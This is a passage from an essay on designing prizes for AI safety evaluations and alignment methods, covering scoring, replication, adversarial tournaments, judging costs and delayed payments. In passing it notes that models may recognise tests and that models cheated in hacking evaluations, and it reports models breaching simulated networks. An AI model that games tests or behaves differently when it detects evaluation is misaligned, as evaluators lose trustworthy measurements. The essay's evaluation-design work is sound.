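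Paying by rank weakens this incentive. A team that expects to come tenth gains little from honest predictions, so it may exaggerate them and hope to get lucky. If a program predicts a 70% probability for each of 1,000 answers, and that probability is accurate, chance will typically move its score by about 0.006, which could be more than the gap between the top teams. Contestants could also try to look up or extract the hidden answers. Stanford's rules ban this, along with web search by the AI models that contestants' programs use, and the organisers planned to review the top entries by hand.

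To adapt this for safety, a funder could have contestants run their evaluations on current models and then predict how newer models will behave in long simulated jobs. This would test whether the evaluations work on both new questions and unseen systems. The funder would have fewer results to score, because only a few important models come out each year.

The Brier score also barely rewards warnings about rare events. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of jobs, correctly predicting 1% gives an average score of 0.0099, while predicting that it never will gives 0.0100. The funder would need to include many situations in which the behaviour is more common, or give more weight to the dangerous cases. A bad evaluation could still look accurate if the model recognises both the evaluation and the simulated job as tests.

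### Asking rivals to replicate the work

Finalists have the skills to check one another's work. Each team could rerun a rival's evaluation or apply a rival's alignment method to a different model, much as teams in NIST's cryptography competitions attack each other's designs. The funder would learn whether the original team's instructions are complete and whether the results depend on choices that only that team knew how to make.

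A finalist also has a reason to report that a rival's work failed. Suppose a false report is worth $4,000 to a team, and the organisers recheck one report in five. If an exposed report earns nothing, the penalty has to exceed $16,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. The organisers could hold back part of each survivor payment until the checks are complete. They should let the original team respond before imposing a penalty, since honest replication attempts can also fail.

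Two finalists could instead agree to approve each other's work. The organisers can make this harder by assigning the checks at random and by paying a bounty for every failure they can confirm.

### Builders, breakers and judges

One proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would turn the criticism of alignment methods into a tournament. In each match, a builder proposes a method, a breaker tries to show that it would fail, and a judge moderates the discussion. Everyone meets several opponents. The judges rank the builders they have seen and separately rank the breakers, so builders compete only against other builders. Contestants could stay anonymous and argue in writing, which would make entering easier and leave a record for others to study.

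This format is useful because finding a flaw in a plan is often easier than proving that the plan works. A judge who could not assess a method alone may understand a specific example of how it would fail. The ELK organisers sorted about 90% of their proposals into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them, so one good objection can often eliminate many entries. If contestants find these objections themselves, experts have more time for the proposals that survive.

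But contestants win by convincing the judge, and a confident breaker might defeat a sound method with a bad argument. Experiments on debate give mixed evidence about how often this happens. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had too little time to read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate similar questions, with a tool that checked whether their quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the questions had known answers and the judges could trust the quotations, and neither is true of arguments about future AI systems.

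Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges who are each independently right 70% of the time reach the right majority decision 78% of the time. If all three fall for the same persuasive argument, the extra judges add nothing. The organisers could measure how often judges make the same mistakes by secretly including some proposals with known fatal flaws and some methods that already work on a simple task.

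Breakers should also have to give a concrete case in which the method fails and run it on a small model wherever possible. Amazon's Nova AI Challenge went further and had attacking and defending programs compete directly, but that was more expensive, as each of the ten teams received $250,000 in sponsorship and cloud credits (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A written tournament could test far more ideas for the same money, and the best few could go on to a practical final.

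### Rationing the judges' time

The AI Alignment Prize was limited partly by the demands on its organisers' time. The jurors Durner describes in OpenAI's red-teaming contest were volunteers, some of them from leading AI companies. Using volunteers keeps costs low but limits how much work a funder can ask for.

Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals, about as many as the ELK prize, and screens them in two rounds before the final.

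| Stage | Entries | Judging per entry | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page summaries | 200 | Two judges, 20 minutes each | 133 hours |
| Full proposals | 40 | Two judges, two hours each | 160 hours |
| Final, including new experiments | 8 | Three judges, 15 hours each | 360 hours |

The whole contest takes about 650 hours of judging. Giving all 200 entries the attention that finalists receive would take 9,000 hours. At $150 an hour, judging costs about $98,000 with stages and $1.35 million without them, before any computing costs.

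The rule for combining the judges' opinions affects which entries advance. Suppose each of two judges independently has a 20% chance of overlooking the best proposal. The contest will eliminate it 36% of the time if both judges must approve an entry, but only 4% of the time if one approval is enough. Requiring only one approval lets through more weak entries, but each takes up only a few hours in the next round. If each judge mistakenly approves one weak entry in ten, about 40 of the 200 will advance.

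A funder can save more time by publishing a list of known ways methods fail and asking contestants to explain how theirs avoids each one. Judges can read these explanations first. The ELK organisers also offered quick feedback on rough outlines when they had time, so contestants could find out early whether an idea might qualify.

### Paying later for tests that last

Tests of AI abilities now become too easy so quickly that a funder may question whether to pay the full prize at once. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

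The UK AI Security Institute has seen this with its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an AI model tries to break into. The institute reports that by May 2026 a single model had completed both of its existing ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. The institute then tested OpenAI's models on a harder range called Zero Energy, which had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that these two models solved it in every completed run.

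Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that the institute's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. The result has some limits, since Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, and that no security team was there to respond. The next version will have separate tests for breaking in from outside and for starting with a foothold inside the network.

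Even so, Zero Energy distinguishes between models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A test that records cost and time can therefore remain useful after every new model passes it.

SWE-bench Verified lost its value for other reasons. OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Models can also cheat during a test. The AI Security Institute reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A funder therefore can't tell whether a test is still useful just by checking that scores are below 100%.

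Suppose the funder pays a winning team $30,000 at once and promises another $20,000 if its evaluation still separates the leading models after a year. The team could spend $6,000 on replacing leaked questions and adding harder ones, which would raise its chance of earning the second payment from 20% to 60%. If the team values money a year away at about 10% less, that increase is worth roughly $7,300, which is more than the work costs.

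The same promise does little to encourage that work before the judges choose a winner. In SafeBench, about 8% of entries won. At those odds, the extra chance of earning the later payment would be worth less than $600 to a contestant. Delayed payment is therefore better for rewarding upkeep after the contest than for getting contestants to build durable tests. The judges can encourage durability earlier by giving credit for spare hidden questions and for tasks that become harder in a controlled way.

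A delayed payment can also reward bad tests. Every model might fail a question with a wrong answer key for years, and a very noisy test will always show differences between models. The funder should require that human experts can solve a sample of the tasks, and that models rank in roughly the same order when it repeats the test. The funder also has to allow for luck, because no contestant controls how fast AI improves. Comparing the winning evaluations with one another after a year would be fairer than setting a fixed score that no model may exceed.

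For evaluations, delaying perhaps a fifth to a third of the prize seems reasonable. A larger share would be hard on small teams and would penalise those whose tests were useful but soon solved. Zero Energy was valuable even though models solved it at the first opportunity, because it gave the government early warning of the models' capabilities.

The funder has more reason to delay a large share of the prize for an alignment method, since it mainly wants to know whether the method works in stronger models. It could keep half the money in a separate account until it has tried the method on a model released after the contest. The funder should pay for that experiment and agree on the test with the team beforehand, so that the team doesn't have to rely on the funder's generosity a year later.
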